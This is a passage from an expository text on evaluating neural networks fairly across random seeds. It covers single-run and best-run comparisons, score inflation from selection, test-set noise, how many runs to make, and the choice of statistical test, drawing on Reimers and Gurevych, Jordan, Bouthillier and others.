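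Li and Talwalkar also retuned an LSTM, the AWD-LSTM, using the same early-stopping method. This lowered its perplexity from 57.3 to 56.3, between the two weight-sharing results of 55.5 and 56.5. By Melis's threshold of 1.0, the retuned LSTM is indistinguishable from the DARTS cell. Tuning the LSTM took 13 days on a graphics processor, while the DARTS search took two. On the other hand, the randomly found cells used training settings that the DARTS researchers had tuned for their own cell. Another LSTM, with the standard cell design but a more flexible output layer, had reached 54.4, lower than any machine-designed cell in the comparison.

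## What goes wrong when single runs or best runs are compared

Two designs can both have good settings and still come out in the wrong order when a researcher trains each of them once. The two name taggers from 2016 show how often this would happen. When Reimers and Gurevych re-ran them, Lample's system had the higher median F1 by 0.17 points. The standard deviations were 0.176 points for Lample's system and 0.241 for Ma and Hovy's. Suppose that both sets of scores follow normal distributions centred on the medians. The gap between one new run of each system then has a standard deviation of

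$$\sqrt{0.176^2 + 0.241^2} = 0.298 \text{ points.}$$

The average gap of 0.17 is 0.57 of these standard deviations above zero. If the gap is normally distributed, it would fall below zero in 28% of single-run comparisons, putting Ma and Hovy's system first. In about 7% of all single-run comparisons, that system would lead by at least 0.27 points, its published margin.

Reimers and Gurevych showed in 2018 that a significance test on the test set, the usual safeguard against chance, does not stop researchers from mistaking a chance difference between runs for a real difference between models. They also showed that picking the best of many runs does not prevent this error.

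### Comparing an approach with itself

Reimers and Gurevych compared a learning approach with itself, so any finding that one side was better had to be wrong. They used a tagger with two bidirectional LSTM layers of 100 units and a conditional random field on top. For each of seven tasks, they trained 100,000 models with the same code, settings and computer, changing only the random numbers. They then randomly assigned half of the models to "approach A" and the rest to "approach Ã".

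They compared two models with a bootstrap test, which builds 10,000 artificial test sets by drawing sentences from the real one at random, with repeats, and measures how much the gap between the models' scores varies across them. A gap that is large compared with this variation is unlikely to be due to the choice of test sentences. They used the common threshold of p < 0.05, so they expected two identical approaches to differ significantly in at most 5% of comparisons.

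They applied this test to single runs, and then to the best of 50 runs from each side, chosen by validation score. Finally, they compared the average test scores of 25 runs from each side with a t-test. The table shows how often each method found a significant difference.

| Task | Single runs | Best of 50 runs | 25 runs against 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, including generic (ACE 2005) | 29.0% | 24.9% | 4.7% |
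| Events (ACE 2005) | 34.5% | 29.1% | 4.7% |
| Chunking (CoNLL 2000) | 18.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| Names in English (CoNLL 2003) | 31.0% | 21.7% | 5.2% |
| Names in German (CoNLL 2003) | 33.2% | 25.7% | 4.8% |
| Names in German (GermEval 2014) | 26.8% | 16.7% | 4.9% |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 10.7% | 9.4% | 4.7% |

Only the comparison of 25 runs with 25 had the expected error rate. (The paper's introduction gives 22% and its abstract 26%. These match the best-of-50 results for English and German names, and single runs did worse.)

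For English names, a gap of about 0.42 F1 points was significant, but 5% of the gaps between single runs were larger than 0.83 points, and the largest was 1.69. If the gaps are normally distributed, 0.83 points is 1.96 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.42 points. About 32% of gaps would then exceed the 0.42-point threshold, close to the 31.0% in the table. Ma and Hovy's published lead of 0.27 points is well below that threshold, so it probably would not have been significant even under the standard test.

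Picking the best of 50 runs helped somewhat, probably because it excluded failed runs. But for English names, the error rate stopped falling after about 40 to 50 runs and was still 21.1% with 100.

Comparisons of other networks have the same problem. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post on machine translation, reports a bootstrap test on two models that differed only in their seed. The test found one better than the other (p = 0.03), though a single pair is weak evidence of how often this happens. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ranked variants of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into simpler features, on 34 measures. The top variant changed across three training seeds on 25 of them.

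The amount of training data can also affect how misleading a single run is. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) studied networks that predict probability distributions instead of single values. For some methods, the variation between runs peaked at particular training-set sizes, and most single runs at those sizes were poor estimates of the average.

### Why a sound test leads to a wrong conclusion

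The bootstrap test compares two trained models, not the approaches that produced them. Different seeds can produce models of different quality, so many of the significant differences in the table were probably real differences between models. But they don't show that one approach is better than the other.

A larger test set makes this mistake more likely. With more sentences, a significance test can detect smaller differences between two models, and two runs of the same approach rarely have exactly the same quality. With unlimited test data, almost every pair of runs would differ significantly.

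Comparing best runs seems safer, because the best run appears to show what an approach can achieve. Reimers and Gurevych explain why it still fails. Every model has a true score, which it would get on unlimited text. Its validation and test scores differ from the true score because both sets are finite:

$$\text{validation score} = \text{true score} + X^{\text{val}}, \qquad \text{test score} = \text{true score} + X^{\text{test}}$$

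Here $X^{\text{val}}$ and $X^{\text{test}}$ are random errors. Suppose two models of approach A, called $A_1$ and $A_2$, have equal validation scores. Their true scores then differ by

$$\text{true}_1 - \text{true}_2 = X^{\text{val}}_2 - X^{\text{val}}_1,$$

and their test scores differ by

$$\text{test}_1 - \text{test}_2 = (X^{\text{val}}_2 - X^{\text{val}}_1) + (X^{\text{test}}_1 - X^{\text{test}}_2).$$

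The gap in test scores therefore contains the errors of both sets.

In their example, $A_1$ has a true score of 80% and $A_2$ has 76%. The validation errors are −2 and +2 points, so both models score 78% on the validation set. The test errors are +1 and −1 points, so they score 81% and 75% on the test set. The best model of a rival approach B scores 79% on the test set. A researcher who happens to pick $A_1$ concludes that A is better than B, and one who picks $A_2$ concludes the opposite.

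Reimers and Gurevych also estimated how large such gaps are for their tagger. In about 95% of cases, two models with the same validation score differ on the test set by at most 0.69 points for English names and 3.68 points for ACE events. Both limits are well above the gaps needed for significance, which were 0.42 and 1.97 points.

### Why selection on a validation set is partly a lottery

The usefulness of a validation score depends on how its noise compares with the real differences between runs. If the true scores of the runs have standard deviation $s$, the validation noise has standard deviation $v$, and both are normal, then the share of a validation lead that is real is, on average,

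$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + v^2}.$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $v = 0.4$ points, a run that leads another by one point on the validation set is actually only 0.2 points better on average. A validation set four times as large would halve the noise and raise the average real difference to 0.5 points.

In the 2018 experiment, the rank correlation between validation and test scores ranged from −0.02 for TempEval events to 0.42 for German names in the CoNLL data. For English names it was 0.23. The best of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the run with the best validation score out of 50 should raise the test score by about 0.23 × 2.25 = 0.52 standard deviations. Single runs had a standard deviation of about 0.30 points, so the expected gain is roughly 0.16 points and requires 50 times the computing.

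Reimers and Gurevych recommend a validation set about as large as the test set. That may not be enough, because the English names data already meet this standard. The derivation also assumes that a model has the same true score on both sets. This may not hold here, because the validation and test articles come from different months.

### How picking the best run inflates its score

If a run is selected by its validation score, its test score is an unbiased estimate of that model's performance, because noise in the test score did not affect the choice. Selecting by test score, or reporting the validation score used for selection, inflates the result because the selected run is likely to have had favourable noise in that score.

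*Winning by Peeking* (2026) gives an approximate formula for this inflation. If $K$ candidates are equally good and their scores have noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score exceeds the true one by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$ on average. The formula overstates the inflation when $K$ is small. For five candidates it gives 1.79 standard deviations, but the exact figure for normal noise is 1.16.

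The test scores of Ma and Hovy's tagger have a standard deviation of 0.241 points, so the best score of five runs would be about 0.28 points too high on average. That is as large as the tagger's published lead over Lample's system. This calculation shows only the size of the effect, not how Ma and Hovy chose their run. The 0.28-point estimate may also be too high for this tagger, since the best of the 86 re-runs was 0.36 points above the median, compared with the 0.59 expected if scores were normally distributed.

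Reporting the best of several seeds instead of their mean inflates the score, and the inflation grows slowly with the number of seeds. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this on 1,965 tabular datasets using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. With random forests, which average many randomised decision trees, reporting the best of five seeds raised AUC by 0.012, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. With logistic regression, the inflation was zero because the loss is convex, so every seed gave the same result.

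When one approach gets more runs than another, its best score tends to be inflated more, which biases the comparison in its favor. If two identical approaches get 50 runs and 10 runs, each of the 60 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the approach with 50 runs wins five times in six. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested this with language-model systems of identical true quality, selecting candidates and reporting scores on the same data. The system with more candidates won 71% to 88% of the time. As its number of candidates rose from 3 to 50, the inflation of its score rose from 1.5 to 4.0 points. Reimers and Gurevych gave both sides 50 runs, so their error rates do not include this bias.

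Fresh data can correct an inflated score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that score well on a small set of questions. Scoring only the starting and final versions on 64 unused questions took a tenth of the evaluation budget, removed the bias in the reported gain, and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

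Even without inflation, the best result and the average result measure different things. *The FID Lottery* (2026) scored 25 training runs of an image generator, using ten random seeds to generate images from each. The training run with the best single score did not have the best average.

### Whether the differences between runs are real

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that for some standard image networks, models trained with different seeds differ little in quality, and most of the variation between runs comes from the test set being finite. The argument so far has assumed that quality does differ between seeds.

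Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so almost none of their advantage carried over to new images.

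This happens when errors are independent from one image to the next. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two results are unrelated, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. Each image is then like a separate biased coin, and scores vary between runs because some runs get more images right by chance. Testing on more images would reduce this variation.

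To estimate the variation in true quality, Jordan subtracts the part that independent errors would produce. Let $V$ be the variance of the test score across runs, $n$ the number of test items, and $v_i$ the variance across runs of the result on item $i$, which is 1 if wrong and 0 if right. The estimate is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{true}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\right).$$

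The quantity in brackets is the covariance term in Zhou and colleagues' formula. It measures how much items succeed or fail together. For the 64-epoch networks, independent errors would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. This leaves a standard deviation of only 0.033 points in true accuracy.

Some of this test-set variation is unavoidable. Among the images that 30% to 40% of the networks label "cat", about 30% to 40% really are cats. Jordan proves that when a two-class task has this property and the networks' true quality hardly varies, the variance of the test score is about the error rate divided by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of test items. With 10% errors on 10,000 items, the standard deviation is about 0.22 percentage points. The formula closely fitted 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10 ($R^2 = 0.996$).

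The result does not hold for all training. Jordan's estimates, in percentage points, were:

| Network and task | Standard deviation of test score | Estimated standard deviation of true score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet on CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| ResNet on CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned to detect paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned to detect paraphrases | 2.24 | 2.08 |

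The short runs and the runs of BERT-large, the larger of two versions of a transformer, produced models that really differed in quality. Models also differed when they were tested on data unlike their training data. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on the usual validation images and 0.257 on sketches. The first version of the paper, *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), called the variance "Harmless and Inevitable" in its subtitle. These exceptions justify the more neutral title of the later version.

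Where Jordan's result holds, someone who needs one good network can train it once, because picking the best-scoring seed only overfits the test set. Single-run comparisons between designs are still unreliable, whatever causes the noise. If each design's CIFAR-10 scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 points across runs, the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.21, so a design with a true advantage of 0.1 points would score lower about 32% of the time.

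Averaging many runs reduces this noise, but runs on the same split into training and test data share an error that no number of extra runs can remove. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compared 20 runs on one fixed split with 20 runs on 20 different splits, in an experiment with 100 training examples. The average score varied 1.7 to 2.0 times as much with the fixed split.

### Whether this explains the taggers' results

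Reimers and Gurevych's error rates are an indirect check on whether LSTM taggers behave like Jordan's image networks. If a run gets an item wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of other items, two runs disagree on that item with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The bootstrap test estimates the noise from these disagreements, so with independent errors it would already account for the variation between runs. It would then find significant differences at about the nominal rate, but it found them in 31% of pairs.

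That nominal rate may be 10% rather than 5%, because the bootstrap method they cite (Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein, 2012) is one-sided. If they applied it to whichever model was ahead, equal models would differ significantly in about 10% of pairs. The TempEval results, 10.7% for single runs and 9.4% for best runs, would then roughly match Jordan's account. The correlation between validation and test scores on that task was also close to zero.

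For English names, by contrast, test-set noise explains only about a quarter to a third of the variance in the gaps between two runs. A gap that just reaches significance is about 2 of the bootstrap's standard deviations, or 1.7 if the test is one-sided, so the threshold of 0.42 points implies noise with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.25 points. The actual gaps had a standard deviation of 0.42 points. The remaining variance suggests real differences in how well the models handle the test articles.

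If those differences had carried over fully to the validation articles, the correlation between the two scores should have been nearer 0.7 than 0.23. One possible explanation is Jordan's finding about unfamiliar data, since the test articles come from a later period. Another is that the bootstrap underestimates the noise because it treats sentences as independent. The same names recur throughout an article, so a model that misses a name once may miss it in several sentences. The published figures aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

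### Training variance and test-set error in 2026

Recent fine-tuning results show that an error bar can be misleading when it covers only the test set. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* puts the sampling error of its 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points, and the variation from training at roughly twice that. Its three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With so few runs, the 95% interval for that standard deviation is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. But if ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error from test sampling is 1.7 points, which is below the entire interval.

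Errors in this study were far from independent. On the logic questions, changing the seed cut one model's accuracy from 84.7% to 17.3% on questions whose correct answer was "true", while its accuracy on questions with the other two answers stayed the same. The model had shifted towards answering "unknown", and testing it on more questions of the same kind would not have made that shift smaller.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested directly whether seeds that happen to give good results keep giving them. They trained ten small ResNets on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They then used 100 images to measure each network's certified robustness, which is the share of test inputs for which a program can prove that no change below a given size would alter the network's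 answer.

On MNIST, the ten networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. But at one size of input change, their certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and correlated the networks' results on one half with their results on the other. Across the sizes tested, the correlation ranged from 0.966 to 0.989 on MNIST, but from 0.311 to 0.834 on the Mars images.

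They doubt that Jordan's result extends to certified robustness, and the MNIST results support that doubt because some seeds really did produce much more robust networks. The Mars results are harder to interpret. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.311 has a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.79. Each half also had only 50 images, so luck on individual images could add up to about 7 points of noise, more than the 5.9-point spread between seeds at that size of change.

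On MNIST, choosing the most robust of several networks would therefore give a user a better network, but comparing two training methods with one run each would be almost worthless. At the perturbation size where the spread was greatest, the gap between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of about 41 points. Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper was between 2.0 and 9.9 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. They used other networks and datasets, where the seed may matter less, but readers cannot tell without repeated runs.

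## Choosing what to vary, how many runs to make and which test to use

Comparing averages over 25 runs keeps false positives near 5%, but a researcher still has to choose which claim to test, what should differ between runs, how many runs to make and which test to apply. The claim comes first because the other choices depend on it.

### A higher average or a better chance of winning

Reimers and Gurevych give two definitions of a superior learning approach. Under one, A is better than B if its expected test score $S_A$ is higher. Under the other, A is better if a new run of A has more than an even chance of matching or beating a new run of B:

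$$E[S_A] > E[S_B] \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(S_A \ge S_B) > 0.5$$

If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, the definitions always pick the same winner. With skewed scores they can disagree. Suppose tagger A scores 90.8 in nine runs out of ten and 80.0 in the tenth, because training sometimes fails, while tagger B always scores 90.5. A's average is 89.72, which is 0.78 points below B's, yet A wins 90% of single-run comparisons. A is the better choice for someone who can spot a failed run on the validation set and retrain, but B is probably better for a system that retrains every night without human supervision.

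Reveron-Fonseca's comparison of an LSTM agent with a memory-free network that receives the time step is a milder case. The LSTM's average lead of 3.3 points is probably real (p = 0.021), but the LSTM was ahead on only 12 of 20 seeds. Two agents with equal chances would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the LSTM scores higher on average, but not that it is more likely to win on a given seed. Reveron-Fonseca had also set a minimum lead of 15 points before the runs, so the claim failed despite its small p-value. Setting such a minimum in advance is sensible because, with enough runs, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant.

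Reimers and Gurevych describe the chance-of-winning definition as a comparison of medians, but the model with the higher median is not always more likely to win. Suppose A scores 90.1 in 40% of runs and 90.5 in the rest, while B scores 90.4 in 60% of runs and 90.6 in the rest. A has the higher median, 90.5 against 90.4. But A wins only when it scores 90.5 and B scores 90.4, which happens 36% of the time.

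### What to vary between runs

Both definitions treat the training, validation and test data as random draws from a larger population. Most researchers have one dataset with one fixed split and vary only the seed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much variation this leaves out.

They used five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, outlining objects in images, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one text follows from another, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They trained a convolutional network for each image task, the transformer BERT for both language tasks, and a small feed-forward network for the protein task. For each source of variation, such as initial weights, data order or dropout, they trained 200 times and changed only that source's seed.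 To vary the data, they drew each training set at random with replacement and tested on items they had not drawn. To vary the hyperparameter tuning, they repeated each of three search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search.

Redrawing the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the data order. On average, tuning caused about as much as the initial weights. As in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, the separate variances did not add up to the total.

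On the three classification tasks, redrawing the data made scores vary about as much as independent errors on the test items would. At a 10% error rate, such errors give a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 test items and 1.7 with 300. Much of this variation therefore comes from the limited size of the test set.

None of the five networks was an LSTM, and three started mostly from pretrained weights. For BERT, the seed for the initial weights affected only the final classifier. Initial weights could matter more for an LSTM trained from scratch, so the ranking of the sources of variance is more useful here than their exact proportions.

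In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) re-examined nine part-of-speech taggers published between 2000 and 2018, all reported to have state-of-the-art accuracy on the same standard split. They could not reliably reproduce some of the rankings on randomly generated splits.

Random splits do not suit every claim. In the English names data, mixing the training articles with the later test articles would mean testing the model on text from the same period as its training data, which is a different and easier task. With time series, a random split can let a network train on data from after the period it is tested on. Moving the cut-off date between training and test data varies the split and avoids both problems.

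### Tuning once or tuning every time

Ideally, every run would repeat the whole procedure, including the hyperparameter search. With $T$ trials per search and $k$ runs, this takes about $kT$ trainings, while tuning once and reusing the settings takes about $k+T$. For 200 trials and 100 runs, tuning once takes 300 trainings instead of 20,000. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, 100 runs took 21 hours with a single search and 1,070 hours with a new search each time.

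The cheaper method has a drawback. If the single search happens to find unusually good or bad settings, every later run inherits them. Runs that share such accidents are correlated. If each has variance $v$ and the average correlation between two runs is $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average of } k \text{ runs}) = \frac{v}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho v.$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $\rho v$ instead of zero. With $\rho = 0.5$, the average of a hundred runs is slightly less precise than the average of two independent runs. Correlated test items limit the precision of an accuracy score in the same way.

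Bouthillier and colleagues found that when they tuned once and then varied only the initial weights, adding runs never made the average more precise than about two full repetitions of the procedure would. Varying only the data splits raised this limit to between two and ten repetitions, depending on the task. Varying everything except the tuning raised it to between two and 100, without extra computation. Randomising more sources of variation makes the average more precise because the runs share fewer random choices.

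### Whether varying only the seed is enough

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, considers it risky to compare designs using score distributions from runs that vary only the seed. Bethard regards the seed as a hyperparameter like any other. Most of these runs produce suboptimal models, so they are poorly suited to comparing the best model each design can produce. They are also a small and biased sample of everything a design can produce, because they all use one configuration.

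In June 2021, Bethard searched an archive of language-processing papers for the phrases "random seed" and "neural network". Of 85 relevant papers, 24 compared designs by varying only the seed and another 24 used a single fixed seed. Bethard considers both practices risky. The remaining 37 used seeds to select a model, build an ensemble or measure how sensitive a network is to its seed. The search missed papers that never mention a seed, many of which probably used only one.

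Bethard's alternatives also have problems. To compare the best models, Bethard recommends tuning the seed and then testing the two winners on resampled test sets. This closely resembles the best-of-50 comparison, which can show which trained model is better, as a leaderboard requires, but not which design is better. To compare families of models, Bethard recommends sampling all hyperparameters at random. The result depends on the ranges chosen, and a design that fails at many learning rates could lose even if it is better after tuning.

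Varying only the seed tests which of two published configurations tends to do better when retrained unchanged. Many readers have this narrower question, and the hyperparameters are fixed in that situation. It is a mistake to present the answer as a general ranking of the two designs. The table shows which experiment suits each question.

| Question | What to vary | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
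| Will this trained model beat that one on similar text? | Test sentences | Both sets of weights |
| Which configuration trains better models on this dataset? | Seed | Settings and data split |
| Which configuration trains better models on other data of this kind? | Seed and data split | Settings |
| Which design is better after tuning? | Seed, data split and search | Search ranges and budget |
| Which design is better with untuned settings? | Seed and all hyperparameters | Ranges of the hyperparameters |

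One design may also perform better than another with small training sets but worse with large ones. Reimers and Gurevych therefore include a range of training-set sizes in both of their definitions, though most comparisons test only one size.

### How many runs to make

Suppose single-run scores have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and each system gets $n$ independent runs. The gap between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level finds the gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A normally distributed gap has an 80% chance of passing this threshold if the true gap lies another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting the true gap equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

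$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(s_1^2+s_2^2)}{\text{gap}^2} \text{ runs per system.}$$

For the two name taggers, the standard deviations are 0.176 and 0.241, and the gap, estimated from the difference in medians, is 0.17 points. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.0891 / 0.0289 = 24.2, which rounds up to 25 runs of each system. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs.

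The right-hand column below uses a standard deviation of 0.40 for both systems, roughly the value for randomly drawn configurations on the same task.

| True gap in F1 | Runs per system, published taggers | Runs per system, standard deviation 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 70 | 251 |
| 0.17 | 25 | 87 |
| 0.27 | 10 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 11 |

The right-hand column also applies to perplexity on the Penn Treebank if the variation of 0.4 that Melis and colleagues measured is a standard deviation. Detecting a perplexity gap of 0.5 would then take 11 runs of each network. The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is very small, because it treats the standard deviations as known, so the entry of 3 should be 4 or 5.

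A pilot experiment can supply the standard deviations, but only roughly. With five runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the calculated number of runs could be eight times too low. With ten runs, the interval is 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The gap in the formula should be the smallest difference that would matter, and it should be chosen before the main runs. Adding runs until the difference becomes significant produces too many false positives.

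The formula assumes that averaging $n$ runs divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. Reimers and Gurevych's experiment with identical taggers tests this assumption. They averaged the scores of $n$ runs on each side of the comparison and recorded the difference that chance alone exceeded 5% of the time. The predictions below divide their single-run difference by $\sqrt{n}$.

| Runs averaged | English names, measured | English names, predicted | ACE events, measured | ACE events, predicted |
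|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | – | 4.32 | – |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 2.41 | 2.49 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The square-root law fits closely. Even with ten runs each, two identical taggers differ by more than 0.26 points on English names in one comparison out of twenty. If the true gap were 0.26 points, the measured difference would exceed that threshold only about half the time, so the sample-size formula gives a larger number of runs than the table alone might suggest.

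### When a shared seed pairs two runs

Many researchers train both designs with seeds 1 to 10 and compare them seed by seed. This helps only if a seed that is good for one design also tends to be good for the other. If the paired scores have correlation $r$, the variance of their difference is

$$s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2r s_1 s_2.$$

This expression replaces $s_1^2+s_2^2$ in the sample-size formula. For the taggers, a correlation of 0.5 would cut the requirement from 25 runs of each to 13. With no correlation, pairing saves nothing. (Bouthillier and colleagues give the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as $s_1+s_2$, which overstates the benefit of pairing. The variances add, not the standard deviations.)

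Using the same seed for two different architectures helps little, as Reveron-Fonseca's results showed. Giving both the same random data split is more promising, because a split with difficult test items lowers both scores. A separate random number generator can also give both the same order of training examples, but this may not help much, since Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit scattered the results almost as widely as changing the seed. So even two versions of one architecture with identical initial weights may get nearly unrelated scores.

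Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing when in doubt because, they argue, it does no harm. With few runs, however, pairing slightly raises the threshold for significance. With five runs of each system, the t-value must exceed 2.78 in a paired t-test, against 2.31 in an unpaired test with equal variances. Plotting one system's scores against the other's will show whether they are correlated enough for pairing to help.

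### Which test to use

The main options differ in the claim they test and in how few runs can give a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

| Test | What it compares | Main assumption | Fewest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | Average scores | The averages are roughly normal | 2 per system |
| Mann–Whitney U test | Every run of A with every run of B | With no difference, both distributions are the same | 4 per system |
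| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Differences within pairs | The pairs are real and the differences symmetrical | 6 pairs |
| Almost stochastic order | Whole distributions | There are enough runs to estimate both distributions | No fixed minimum |

Welch's t-test divides the difference between the two systems' average scores by its standard error and allows the systems to have different spreads. It needs only the averages, standard deviations and numbers of runs, so a reader can apply it to published figures. It works poorly when there are few runs and one of them is extreme.

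The Mann–Whitney test counts how often a run of A beats a run of B, so it suits a claim about the chance that A wins. It uses only the order of the scores, so extreme scores have little effect. But if one system's scores vary much more than the other's, the test can give misleading p-values even when each system wins half the time.

The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether the larger ones favour one side. It needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level. If there is no real difference, each pair is equally likely to favour either side, so all six favour the same side with probability 2/64, or 0.031. With five pairs, the probability is 2/32, or 0.063. Reimers and Gurevych therefore recommend that teams in shared competitions submit at least six models each, but detecting a small gap takes many more. When Reimers and Gurevych compared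 identical taggers using 25 runs from each side, the Wilcoxon test gave false positives 4.7% to 5.0% of the time. If the differences are skewed, a sign test on the number of wins tests the chance of winning more directly.

Bouthillier and colleagues propose a rule based on the same claim. The researcher calculates the share of pairs that A wins, then resamples the pairs to get a 95% interval for that share. A counts as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, winning 75% of pairs corresponds to an average lead of 0.95 standard deviations.

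Bouthillier and colleagues simulated this rule with 50 runs per system. It wrongly declared a winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of the differences large enough to count. Comparing single runs gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of those differences. Comparing averages against a fixed threshold gave under 5% false positives but missed about 90%. The threshold was about two standard deviations, to match typical published gains, so it was bound to miss leads of one standard deviation. They note that a t-test would adjust the threshold to the variance and the number of runs. The simulation is therefore evidence against fixed thresholds, but it does not show that their rule is better than a t-test.

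The rule is also more lenient than it looks, because its upper condition requires only that the data do not exclude 0.75. A model that wins 20 of 29 pairs passes, with a share of 0.69 and an interval of about 0.52 to 0.86. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs to get a 95% chance of detecting a true share of 0.75, but they took that number from a formula for the Mann–Whitney test, which uses every combination of runs. With only 29 matched pairs and the same true share, the chance of winning at least 20 is about 83%.

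The rule is unreliable with very few runs. If A wins three pairs out of three, it also wins 100% of the pairs in every resample, so the interval has no width and A passes. If the two designs were identical, A would still win all three pairs one time in eight. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend their interval only when the share of pairs won is below 95%.

The rule gives a borderline result for the two name taggers. If their scores are normally distributed, Lample's system wins about 72% of single-run comparisons. With enough runs, its lead would be statistically significant but too small to be meaningful under the rule.

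Almost stochastic order compares the distributions rank by rank. Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019) introduced it to language processing in *Deep Dominance*. If A's worst run beats B's worst, A's second worst beats B's second worst, and so on to the top, A is ahead under both definitions of superiority. Usually the order reverses at some ranks, and the test measures how serious those reversals are:

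$$\varepsilon = \frac{\int_{q_A(t)<q_B(t)} \left(q_A(t)-q_B(t)\right)^2 dt}{\int_0^1 \left(q_A(t)-q_B(t)\right)^2 dt}$$

Here $q_A(t)$ is the score that a fraction $t$ of A's runs fall below. An $\varepsilon$ of 0 means A is never behind, and 1 means it is never ahead. The test favours A if a confidence bound on $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5. Because the formula squares the differences, a rare large failure can outweigh many small wins. For the tagger that scores 90.8 nine times out of ten and 80.0 otherwise, $\varepsilon$ is 0.99, so the test favours its rival even though the rival loses 90% of single-run comparisons.

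Testing several claims raises the chance that at least one succeeds by luck. Reveron-Fonseca used Holm's correction, which requires smaller p-values as the number of claims grows. A Wilcoxon test across datasets treats each dataset as one pair, and Bouthillier and colleagues note that papers in the field often have only three to five datasets. With so few, the test can never reach p < 0.05.

### Scores that fall into two clusters

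Some networks either learn a task or fail at it, and then the average may describe no run at all. Li and Lu (2026), in *State Propagation Also Satisfies*, trained small recurrent networks to report after every digit whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. The training sequences had 16 digits and the test sequences had 64. CSP, their own design, stores its memory as angles and comes in two versions that they describe as algebraically equivalent. Mamba, an existing design, updates its memory in a way that depends on the input. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

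| Seed | CSP-Vanilla | CSP-Fast | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 73.1 | 89.5 | 67.7 |
| 43 | 71.6 | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| 44 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 69.6 |
| 45 | 73.7 | 75.9 | 59.5 |
| 46 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 67.3 |
| Mean | 78.2 | 75.6 | 66.1 |

Four of the CSP-Vanilla runs scored between 71.6% and 73.7%, and one scored 100%. No run came within four points of the mean. Li and Lu warn that the mean is misleading here and give every run's score in an appendix.

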